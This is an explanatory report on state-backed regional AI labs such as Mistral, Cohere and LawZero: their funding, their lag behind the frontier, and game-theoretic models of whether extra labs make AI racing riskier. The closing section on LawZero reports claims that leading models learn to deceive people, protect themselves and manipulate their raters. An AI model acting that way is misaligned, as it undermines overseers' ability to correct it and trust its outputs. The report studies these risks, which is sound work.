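# Regional champion AI labs and the safety of frontier competition

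## What regional champion labs are and how far they trail the frontier

A regional champion lab is an AI developer outside the United States and China that a government or philanthropy backs so that its region has its own advanced AI. Mistral, in Paris, is the best known. Canada has Cohere and LawZero, Switzerland has the Apertus project, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea have their own programmes, and the European Union backs the EUROPA consortium. Most of the public funding for these efforts came after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments had to consider what relying on a few foreign firms for such an important technology would mean.

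The policy is usually called sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, computing power or data a country controls without depending on a foreign supplier. Few countries come close to that. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, defines it more loosely as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The paper concludes that no "middle power" can match American or Chinese spending, and that even the two superpowers cannot be fully self-sufficient. It recommends four strategies, none of which involves building a lab that overtakes the leaders: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging with a mix of suppliers.

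Regional champion labs matter to people who study AI safety because these labs could change competition at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the few labs that build them. In late 2026 the frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. A long-standing fear is that competition among them creates racing pressure, an incentive to cut safety work or release sooner because a rival might get ahead. A state-backed newcomer could add to that pressure, relieve it, or be too far behind to affect it. The outcome depends a good deal on who funds the newcomer and how far behind it is.

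### Four kinds of champion

Mistral and Cohere are venture-funded companies with government support that sell models and services to businesses and governments. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that the French and German governments supported the 2023 financing rounds of Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, and backed both companies politically. It also reports that the Canadian government led what was then Cohere's latest round.

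Some regional champion labs are public consortia with no shareholders to satisfy. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on a publicly owned machine. The EU has a larger consortium, EUROPA, which must release its model openly.

In Abu Dhabi, the state owns or directs the labs. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) builds other models with G42, a technology group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. South Korea's government directs labs it does not own. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams, most of them led by large companies, to build national models with state-supplied chips, and it has since dropped some of the teams after evaluations.

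The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 as a donor-funded non-profit to develop AI that is safe by design. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an older philanthropic lab, falls outside the definition of a regional champion because it is in Seattle, but it is the standard example of how much a non-profit can publish.

These labs have different aims, and many never set out to reach the frontier. Chavez found that the most common aim of government-led projects was to protect national languages and cultures. Taiwan's national academy saw why this might matter in 2023, when its model for traditional Chinese text gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's holiday, not Taiwan's. Other governments wanted insurance against losing access to foreign models, a boost to the local economy, or a say in international negotiations over AI rules. Singapore's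 SEA-LION project shows how small these projects could be. Its first models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), compared with the roughly 1.8 trillion that Chavez gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. SEA-LION still did better than GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages.

Nearly all the state-backed models in Chavez's survey were open to some degree. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and records, so outsiders can study why it behaves as it does. Apertus and Ai2's OLMo models are fully open, while Mistral's flagship is only open-weight. For a government, openness is a cheap way to spread the national language and a safeguard against a supplier that raises prices or withdraws. It also lets small projects start from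 a foreign model and gain sovereignty by adapting and running it themselves. Taiwan's TAIDE and the second SEA-LION started from Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, and K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 released in 2025, started from a model by China's Alibaba.

The table sets out the money. The sums for Singapore and for TII come from Chavez and reflect the position in 2024.

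| Lab or project | Who pays | Disclosed sum | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Private investors, with some public funds | €3 billion in September 2026 | Large 4, open-weight, October 2026 |
| Cohere (Canada) | Private investors, Canadian government | Up to C$240 million of public money for computing, 2024 | Command A+, North Mini Code |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Federal universities and supercomputing centre | About CHF 20 million for the wider Swiss AI Initiative | Models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, fully open, 2025 |
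| SEA-LION (Singapore) | Government | $52 million | Open models for 11 regional languages |
| TII (UAE) | Abu Dhabi government | Training budget undisclosed; $300 million for a foundation to spread open models | Falcon family, open-weight |
| G42 and MBZUAI (UAE) | Abu Dhabi state and investors | $1.5 billion from Microsoft to G42, 2024 | K2 Think, open-weight, 2025 |
| South Korea's teams | Science ministry, companies | About 530 billion won, 2025 | Open-weight models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage |
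| LawZero (Canada) | Donors | About $30 million at its founding, 2025 | Research |
| Ai2 (US, for comparison) | Paul Allen's philanthropy, US science foundation, Nvidia | $152 million for open models, 2025 | OLMo family, fully open |

### Mistral's money and the leaders' computing power

Mistral has raised far more than the others in the table. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes as the largest equity round any European technology company has completed. The round included public money from the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU initiative that co-led the round. But Samsung was the lead investor, and the American firms Nvidia, BlackRock and a16z also took part. Mistral clearly uses "sovereignty"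 to mean its customers' control over their AI, rather than who owns Mistral. It says customers keep control of their data, can inspect and modify the model, and can run it on machines that no foreign provider can switch off. By August 2026 it was even preparing to offer GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own European servers.

Much of the new capital will go into computing power, where the distance from the leaders is easiest to see. Mistral trained its largest model, Large 4, on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The run lasted about two months, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Those two facts allow a rough estimate of the total. A chip of this type can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and large training runs typically achieve around a third of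 the peak. Sixty days contain about 5.2 million seconds, so

3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 1/3 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

Lower precision or better efficiency could double the training computation figure. Either way, it is probably a little above 10^25 operations, the systemic-risk threshold above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra safety duties.

Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* sets out a plan for data centres with up to 1 gigawatt of power capacity by 2030, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. To pay for them, Mistral is asking European companies to sign multi-year commitments, which it converts into "European Compute Units" that they can spend on its infrastructure. The travel-technology firm Amadeus and the chip-equipment maker ASML have endorsed the scheme.

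Mistral's target of a gigawatt by 2030 is large for a company of its size, but the leaders are already past it. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with well over a gigawatt due to come online during 2026, four years before Mistral's target date and from a single supplier. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so, and some of that is in data centres that American companies own. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that quarterly additions are growing about 2.5 times a year. Even if that growth slows, a gigawatt in 2030 will be a smaller share of the world's capacity than it would be today.

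### The capability gap in points and months

Computing power is an input to capability. The capability gap is how far a lab's best model trails the frontier, and measuring it requires a scale that covers both old and new models. Leading models soon score near 100 per cent on single tests, and the differences between their scores disappear.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, gets round this by stitching many tests together. Each model m has an ability C, and each test b has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score of the model on the test is

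score = σ( a × (C − D) ),

where σ is the logistic curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score one half. A statistical fit then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded scores at once. Two models that never sat the same test can still be compared, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them with two reference models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is 150.

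On data of 1 September 2026, the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China belongs to Mistral Medium 3.5, which came out on 28 April 2026. It stands at 142.5. Five days earlier OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year. So:

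- gap in points: 161.7 − 142.5 = 19.2
- gap in years: 19.2 ÷ 14 = 1.37
- gap in months: 1.37 × 12 ≈ 16

A second way to estimate the lag, without using the average rate, is to find when a frontier model first reached Mistral's score. OpenAI's o1 did so on 17 December 2024, with 142.7, and Medium 3.5 was released again a little over 16 months later. The agreement is reassuring, but the estimate is less precise than it looks. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Medium 3.5 runs from 139.7 to 145.3, which on the fitted trend line means a lag of about 17 months at the low end and 13 at the high end.

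The second method also works for Mistral's earlier models.

| Mistral model | Released | Score | Best model at the time | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4, 126.2 | 5.2 | 11 |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 2.5 | 3½ |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o3, 147.1 | 11.7 | 8 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 19.2 | 16 |

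In the summer of 2024, Mistral was close behind the frontier. The gap widened after reasoning models arrived and the frontier's pace more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14. Between Medium 3 and Medium 3.5, Mistral gained about 7 points while the frontier gained nearly 15. Over that period, Mistral did not stay a fairly constant distance behind the frontier, which is what a "fast follower" lab aims to do.

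It is harder to tell how far other champions trail the frontier, because Epoch's September list has no score for Cohere, Apertus or the Korean teams. It does include TII's Falcon-180B, which scored 111.7 in September 2023, six months after GPT-4 came out with a score of 126.2. That 14.5-point gap would be about a year of progress at the present rate, but it was well over two years at the slower rate of that period.

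Chinese labs are a useful comparison. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14 months. The best open-weight models of 2026, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind the frontier on average, with a gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, that gap should equal about seven months, but the frontier moves in jumps, so dividing the gap by the yearly rate is least reliable when the gap is small.

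Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026, too late for the September data. Subtracting Mistral's older score from the leaders' newer ones could be misleading, because the scores of existing models can change. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, as Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, and this may account for the shift. The top score has also kept rising, with Claude Fable 5.2 setting a record of 174 in November.

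The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scores Large 4 itself on a different index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the older version of the index, level with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lesser models. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that this made it the best model from outside the United States and China, though behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis released a new version, in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60 per cent of the weight. According to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), Large 4 fell to 25 on this version, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 58. The gap between them therefore grew from 20 points to 33,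 though neither model had changed.

Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points in the same revision. Public test questions may have ended up in training data and inflated these models' earlier scores. The new tests may also happen to cover what the models do worst, especially long scientific tasks, on which most open-weight models scored under 10 per cent. Both probably lowered the scores, but the published results do not show how much each contributed.

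Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, is more optimistic. He told CNBC on 29 September that the American labs' lead is "not extremely large" and that he expected Mistral's next generation to close the gap "very significantly" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He didn't say how he measured the gap. He may have a point if he meant what a bank or a shipping company needs, because a model that matches the frontier of 16 months ago is still useful. But the remark is hard to defend as a description of capability. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and weaker model than Anthropic's leaders, scores 36 on the new index, while Large 4 scores 25. Mensch bases his forecast on the new capital and the computing power it will buy, which is at least a relevant reason. But to narrow the gap, Mistral has to improve by more than 14 points a year, roughly twice its recent pace, with a fraction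 of its rivals' chips.

The gap also varies by subject. Large 4 is strongest in cybersecurity. Mistral reports that it scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then patching it. Several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse the task. A lab's distance from the frontier in general ability can therefore be a poor guide to how much its models will help someone break into a computer.

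### How a trailing lab could affect safety

A hazardous capability is an ability that could help cause large-scale harm, such as attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. A safety framework is a lab's written policy on which risks it tests for, the level at which it acts, and what action it takes.

A regional champion can affect the safety of the whole field most directly by changing the leaders' incentives. If managers at OpenAI or Anthropic fear losing ground to Mistral, they have a reason to hurry. A lab 16 months behind is unlikely to overtake them, but it is more likely to take their customers, since many buyers will settle for a cheaper model that they control.

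A lab that trails the frontier could matter much more under a coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement among developers or states to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow. If the frontier had stopped at 161.7 points in April 2026 and Mistral had stayed outside the agreement, Mistral would have caught up in a little over two and a half years at its recent pace of about 7 points a year, or in 16 months at the frontier's previous pace.

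When a lab releases its models openly, its lag behind the frontier is also the time defenders have to prepare for a hazardous capability. The capability first appears in a closed model, whose developer can monitor users and cut them off, and later in an open model that nobody can recall. Sixteen months of warning is useful if defenders act on it.

A champion could also be a counterweight, making the whole field safer through its methods, its example or the alternative it offers. LawZero exists for this purpose, and fully open models give outside researchers something to study. How much a lag hurts depends on the work. Some safety methods can be developed on a modest model, but the faults in others may appear only on the strongest models.

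The last route is the law, where the capability gap matters least. A government with a domestic lab has an interest in protecting it when writing the rules. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that regulation that impeded innovation could seriously harm a country's prospects in AI. Mistral was then only months old, and its best model was well behind GPT-4.

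## The view that more labs make the race more dangerous

The safety case against funding another AI lab is that competition makes developers careless, so each new competitor adds to the danger. Several researchers have modeled this argument mathematically, which makes it easier to see what it depends on. The models support it fairly well when the new lab is about as capable as the leaders, but much less when it is far behind, as most regional champions probably are.

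### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that later researchers have extended and qualified. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and a journal published it in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It has four quantities:

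- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability falls at random somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, s, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
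- The number of teams is n.

A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, because the race ends when the winner finishes.

Safety can fall by at most one unit, so a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would from one more unit of capability. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a reckless team can beat a more skilled one when µ is small.

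Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

### When every team knows how capable the others are

Suppose the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must set its own safety slightly below s − Δ. It has two options:

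- If it undercuts the leader, it wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. Its payoff is therefore about s − Δ.
- If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s. The runner-up's payoff is (1 − e) × s.

Holding back is at least as good when

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses

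s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1.

The leader's safety is thus its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a more general model. It also derives the runner-up's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is enmity. When the leader's safety is below the cap, the runner-up's score equals the leader's, so the leader cannot add any precautions without losing first place.

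If two labs have capabilities of 3.0 and 2.6 and an enmity of 1, the lead is 0.4, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Adding a third lab with a capability of 1.5 changes nothing, because it would score only 1.5 even with no precautions, while the other two both score 2.6. But if the third lab has a capability of 2.9, it becomes the runner-up and cuts the lead to 0.1. Safety then falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

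Enmity matters as much as the lead. At an enmity of 0.25, the original lead of 0.4 is enough for complete safety, and a third lab at 2.9 reduces safety only to 0.4.

When capabilities are public, a new lab affects the leader's precautions only if it enters the top two. A regional champion about 16 months behind the frontier is far from doing so. In this model, it could threaten the leader only if dropping precautions closed the whole gap, which is hard to believe unless safety work takes up a very large part of a developer's time. And if the leading American labs are already nearly tied, the formula predicts very little safety with or without a champion.

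### Why extra teams add risk on average

Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extra teams usually increase the danger. They average over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random from the same range, 0 to µ. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together. The average lead with n teams is µ / (n + 1), so it shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five.

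Extra teams can also add risk when nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. In that case all the teams choose the same safety, and each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x / µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which is x / n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

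s = µ / (e × n), again capped at 1.

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose from its own carelessness.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Stronger teams choose more safety, and the equilibrium is s = c / (en − e + 1), capped at 1. An extra team lowers the safety that a team of any given capability chooses. But it also makes a weak winner less likely, since the winner is the best of a larger group. When capability matters enough, the second effect is stronger and extra teams make the race safer.

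The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, at two settings. In the first, recklessness can decide the race and enmity is at its maximum. In the second, skill matters much more and enmity is moderate.

| What teams know | 2 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 5 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 2 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
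| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more useful, but it depends on the assumption that new teams are as likely as existing ones to lead. A government that founds a lab today knows the lab will start behind the leaders.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. For regional champions, this advice would favour one joint lab over several national ones, especially if any of the national labs had a real chance of catching up.

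### Luck and desperate laggards

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores, d, and on how decisive the race is, m:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

If m is very large, the state with the higher score is certain to win. If m is small, a weaker state can win by luck. A state that is 1.5 units behind has an 18 per cent chance when m is 1, but only about a 0.01 per cent chance when m is 6. Luck also makes cutting corners less worthwhile for every state, because a slightly better score no longer guarantees victory. The authors find that less decisive races are usually safer.

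They also find that public knowledge can reduce risk. States that see they are hopelessly behind tend to stop competing, and the paper gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of countries that could have built nuclear weapons but did not. The danger is greater when a leader overestimates a follower. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Regional champions are less likely to cause such alarm, because they release most of their models and outsiders can test them.

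One extension of the model is less favourable to regional champions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, as they would if both sides tested or used the technology. The more the loser's choices matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. A champion that never wins could still do harm by releasing a dangerous model.

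Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look more closely at the follower. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology through three levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is safe, which gives a state a reason to wait.

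A laggard with little chance of winning doesn't cut corners, and the overall risk is then often at its lowest. The most dangerous laggard is hostile and capable enough to win, but only by cutting corners. The leader may respond by taking more risks itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Such a race can become safer if the laggard catches up, because the laggard no longer has to cut corners to win.

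For a range of parameter values, the outcome depends only on the product of enmity and the chance that the laggard's inferior technology works. When this product is high, a race with a laggard is riskier than a tie. At intermediate values, a tie is riskier. When it is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe. In one of the paper's examples, the cautious version carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and both states wait if the product is 0.02 or less.

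Most champions are probably low on both factors, since they are well behind and many are in countries allied with the United States. Stafford and colleagues illustrate low enmity with a similar case, in which the United States is developing a new weapon and Britain is unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up. With three racers, they find that one leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the inferior technology rarely works. But they suspect that more actors would increase the risk if states could no longer keep secrets. Two evenly matched powers may hold back because each hopes to be the first to develop a safe and effective version, and that hope fades as more competitors join.

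An experiment also provides some evidence for this view. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a game in which each player represents a company and, in each round, can move one step forward safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps unsafely, with a growing risk of a setback. The player in front after an unknown number of rounds wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which supports the idea of the desperate laggard. But the unsafe option lets a player make up half a step in a single round, while skipping safety tests doesn't fix a real lab's shortage of chips.

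### Models from 2026

The 2013 model gives every team its own fixed capability, so a new team takes nothing away from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead splits a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. With more firms, resources move from safety to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

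This is a strong form of the argument against more labs, and it applies to champions to the extent that they compete for the same chips and researchers. But public money may add resources that would not otherwise have gone into AI, in which case the pool is not fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry" improves welfare in some circumstances.

Gan (2026) quantifies the effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which equal labs choose how much computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets through this period sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but speed raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's profits.

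| Number of equal labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan takes the 75 per cent figure for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration. The other rows follow from that figure, and the percentages rise with the number of labs because each lab keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only a share of the danger it adds, a share that shrinks with each additional lab.

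Much of this depends on how Gan models danger. The main version holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given pace, so adding a fourth lab reduces each lab's share from a third to a quarter. In an alternative version, each lab's hazard stays the same however many labs there are. Labs may then spend less on capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one lab to five.

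The labs in the table are all equal, but Gan's formula for the prize also allows for a follower. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A fourth lab arriving 16 months after three equal leaders would have about 30 per cent of a leader's odds, and a 9 per cent chance of the prize. That chance isn't negligible, but each leader's gain from arriving a month earlier would fall by less than half a per cent. Such a follower gives the leaders almost no new reason to hurry for the prize, so any extra danger would have to come mainly from its own models.

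*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn continuous profits, which rise with a firm's own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. The less capable firm adds no danger of its own as long as it stays behind its rival.

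This model has an equilibrium in which the follower always goes as fast as it can, while the leader may pause to let it catch up. Both firms then advance no faster than safety knowledge. Let g be the speed of safety knowledge as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh find that:

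- if the effective risk of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain this restraint
- if it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are possible
- if it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A higher β, meaning a more damaging rival, lowers the first cutoff. If the risk is constant whenever the frontier is ahead of safety knowledge, stronger rivalry can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because racing together earns both firms less. This is an exception to the view that competition always makes things worse, although the model has only two firms and does not cover what happens when a third joins. The longer firms can hide new models, the harder restraint is to sustain, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before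 its rival responds.

These papers model firms or rival powers in general, while *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) starts from national projects. It uses system dynamics, which maps how causes feed back on one another over time, and defines AI sovereignty partly as the share of a nation's AI computing power that comes from its own sources. In its diagrams, rising demand for AI creates shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. Governments invest to relieve them, but new capacity arrives late and growth eventually levels off. A country that can draw on foreign resources may keep growing for longer.

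Clancy and Naugle suggest that governments may enter an arms race if they start to base decisions on their rivals' relative AI power. Each side could then try to damage the other's supplies as well as build up its own, and they cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. This is a plausible way for sovereign AI to increase international tension. But their model is still a set of diagrams, with no simulation, and it leaves out how much effort developers put into safety. It can help explain why more countries would join a race, but it can't show that AI accidents become more likely when they do.

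### How a state-funded follower differs from the teams in the models

Few of these models include a small, publicly backed lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the contest between the United States and China as one between two equal players, although it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also take part.

The 2013 model's assumption of a single prize is probably the one that fits regional champions worst. In that model, a team that finishes second gets nothing except its share of the winner's success. A champion can finish far behind and still achieve what its government paid for, such as an AI system that works well in the national language or insurance against losing access to foreign suppliers, so it has less reason to take desperate risks. The leading labs also have less to fear from it, unless it takes enough of their customers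 to reduce the money they can raise.

The assumption of a single finish line is also unrealistic, but dropping it doesn't always strengthen the case for regional champions. If the race continues indefinitely, a lab that is irrelevant now could become the runner-up later. An AI system that trails the frontier can also be dangerous in its own right, and the 2013 model omits this risk because its losers never release anything.

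That model also has no regulator, so teams limit their risks only because a disaster would hurt them too. A state that funds a lab can impose conditions on it, and may care about harm to the public that a private company would ignore. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account. Public funding does not guarantee restraint, though, since a government that wants a national success may be as impatient as an investor.

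The models mostly assume that methods don't spread between teams. In practice, methods spread quickly, and several champions have built their AI models on other developers' open ones. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and they would all slow to the pace they would choose together. This doesn't happen if one follower publishes its work while the leaders keep theirs secret. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a more limited exchange, in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A champion with some technical ability might have something to offer in such a deal. But shared methods can also help a distant lab become the capable laggard that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe worry about.

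The argument against more labs is therefore strongest for champions that succeed. If Mistral narrows the gap as much as its chief executive expects, and then overtakes the current runner-up, it will move from the position of the lab at 1.5 in the worked example to that of the lab at 2.9.

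## The view that a publicly funded lab can pull the field towards safety

In most of the models above, a new lab matters because of its speed, but supporters of publicly funded labs care more about what the lab works on. They argue that a lab with no shareholders and no product to sell can spend years on safety methods that a company in a hurry would skip, and then give the results away. On this view, such a lab could pull the field towards safety without ever leading it.

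Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, founded LawZero on this reasoning. Others want a "CERN for AI", a large international lab modelled on the particle-physics centre near Geneva. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has called for one, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. It proposes giving leading researchers ample resources and the freedom to direct their own work, with the shared aim of building AI that people can trust.

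A counterweight could make the field safer in three ways, and each requires something different of the lab.

A publicly funded lab could develop safer methods that other developers adopt. It needn't be close to the frontier to do this, as long as its methods still work on models much stronger than its own.

A publicly funded lab could show that a safer design can compete. A company can defend a risky way of training its models by arguing that nothing else works as well, and a safe system with similar performance would weaken that defence. But the lab would have to come close to the leaders' performance in at least one field.

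A publicly funded lab could also give states an alternative supplier they can rely on. A government whose ministries and hospitals run on one foreign company's models will find it hard to refuse an unsafe update or pass a law the company dislikes. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* lists data theft, service restrictions and unfavourable terms of trade among the risks of depending on American or Chinese providers. The alternative supplier has to be good enough for public work and certain to stay in business, but it doesn't have to be the best.

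LawZero has concentrated on new methods. The European Frontier AI Initiative, a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission for a non-profit lab, puts more weight on competing and on being an alternative.

### LawZero's money

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he cited evidence that leading models were learning to deceive people, protect themselves and pursue goals their developers had not intended. LawZero grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, donors provided about C$40 million (US$30 million). In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero's total funding had by then passed US$35 million.

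In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's research as a possible area of joint work. On 16 September, the two governments announced up to C$300 million in funding for LawZero (LawZero, 2026). If they pay the full amount, it will be more than seven times what donors initially gave and more than four-fifths of all the funding LawZero has disclosed.

LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada, which it will set up with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Nvidia had already donated computing resources in July. These are small sums by frontier standards, and Mistral raised €3 billion in the same month. LawZero has little chance of outspending other labs, so its influence will depend on whether its central idea works.

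### How Scientist AI works

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, trace the danger in current systems to "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that people rate highly, which can teach the model to influence its raters. Bengio and colleagues want a system, called Scientist AI, that can predict what agents will do without being an agent.

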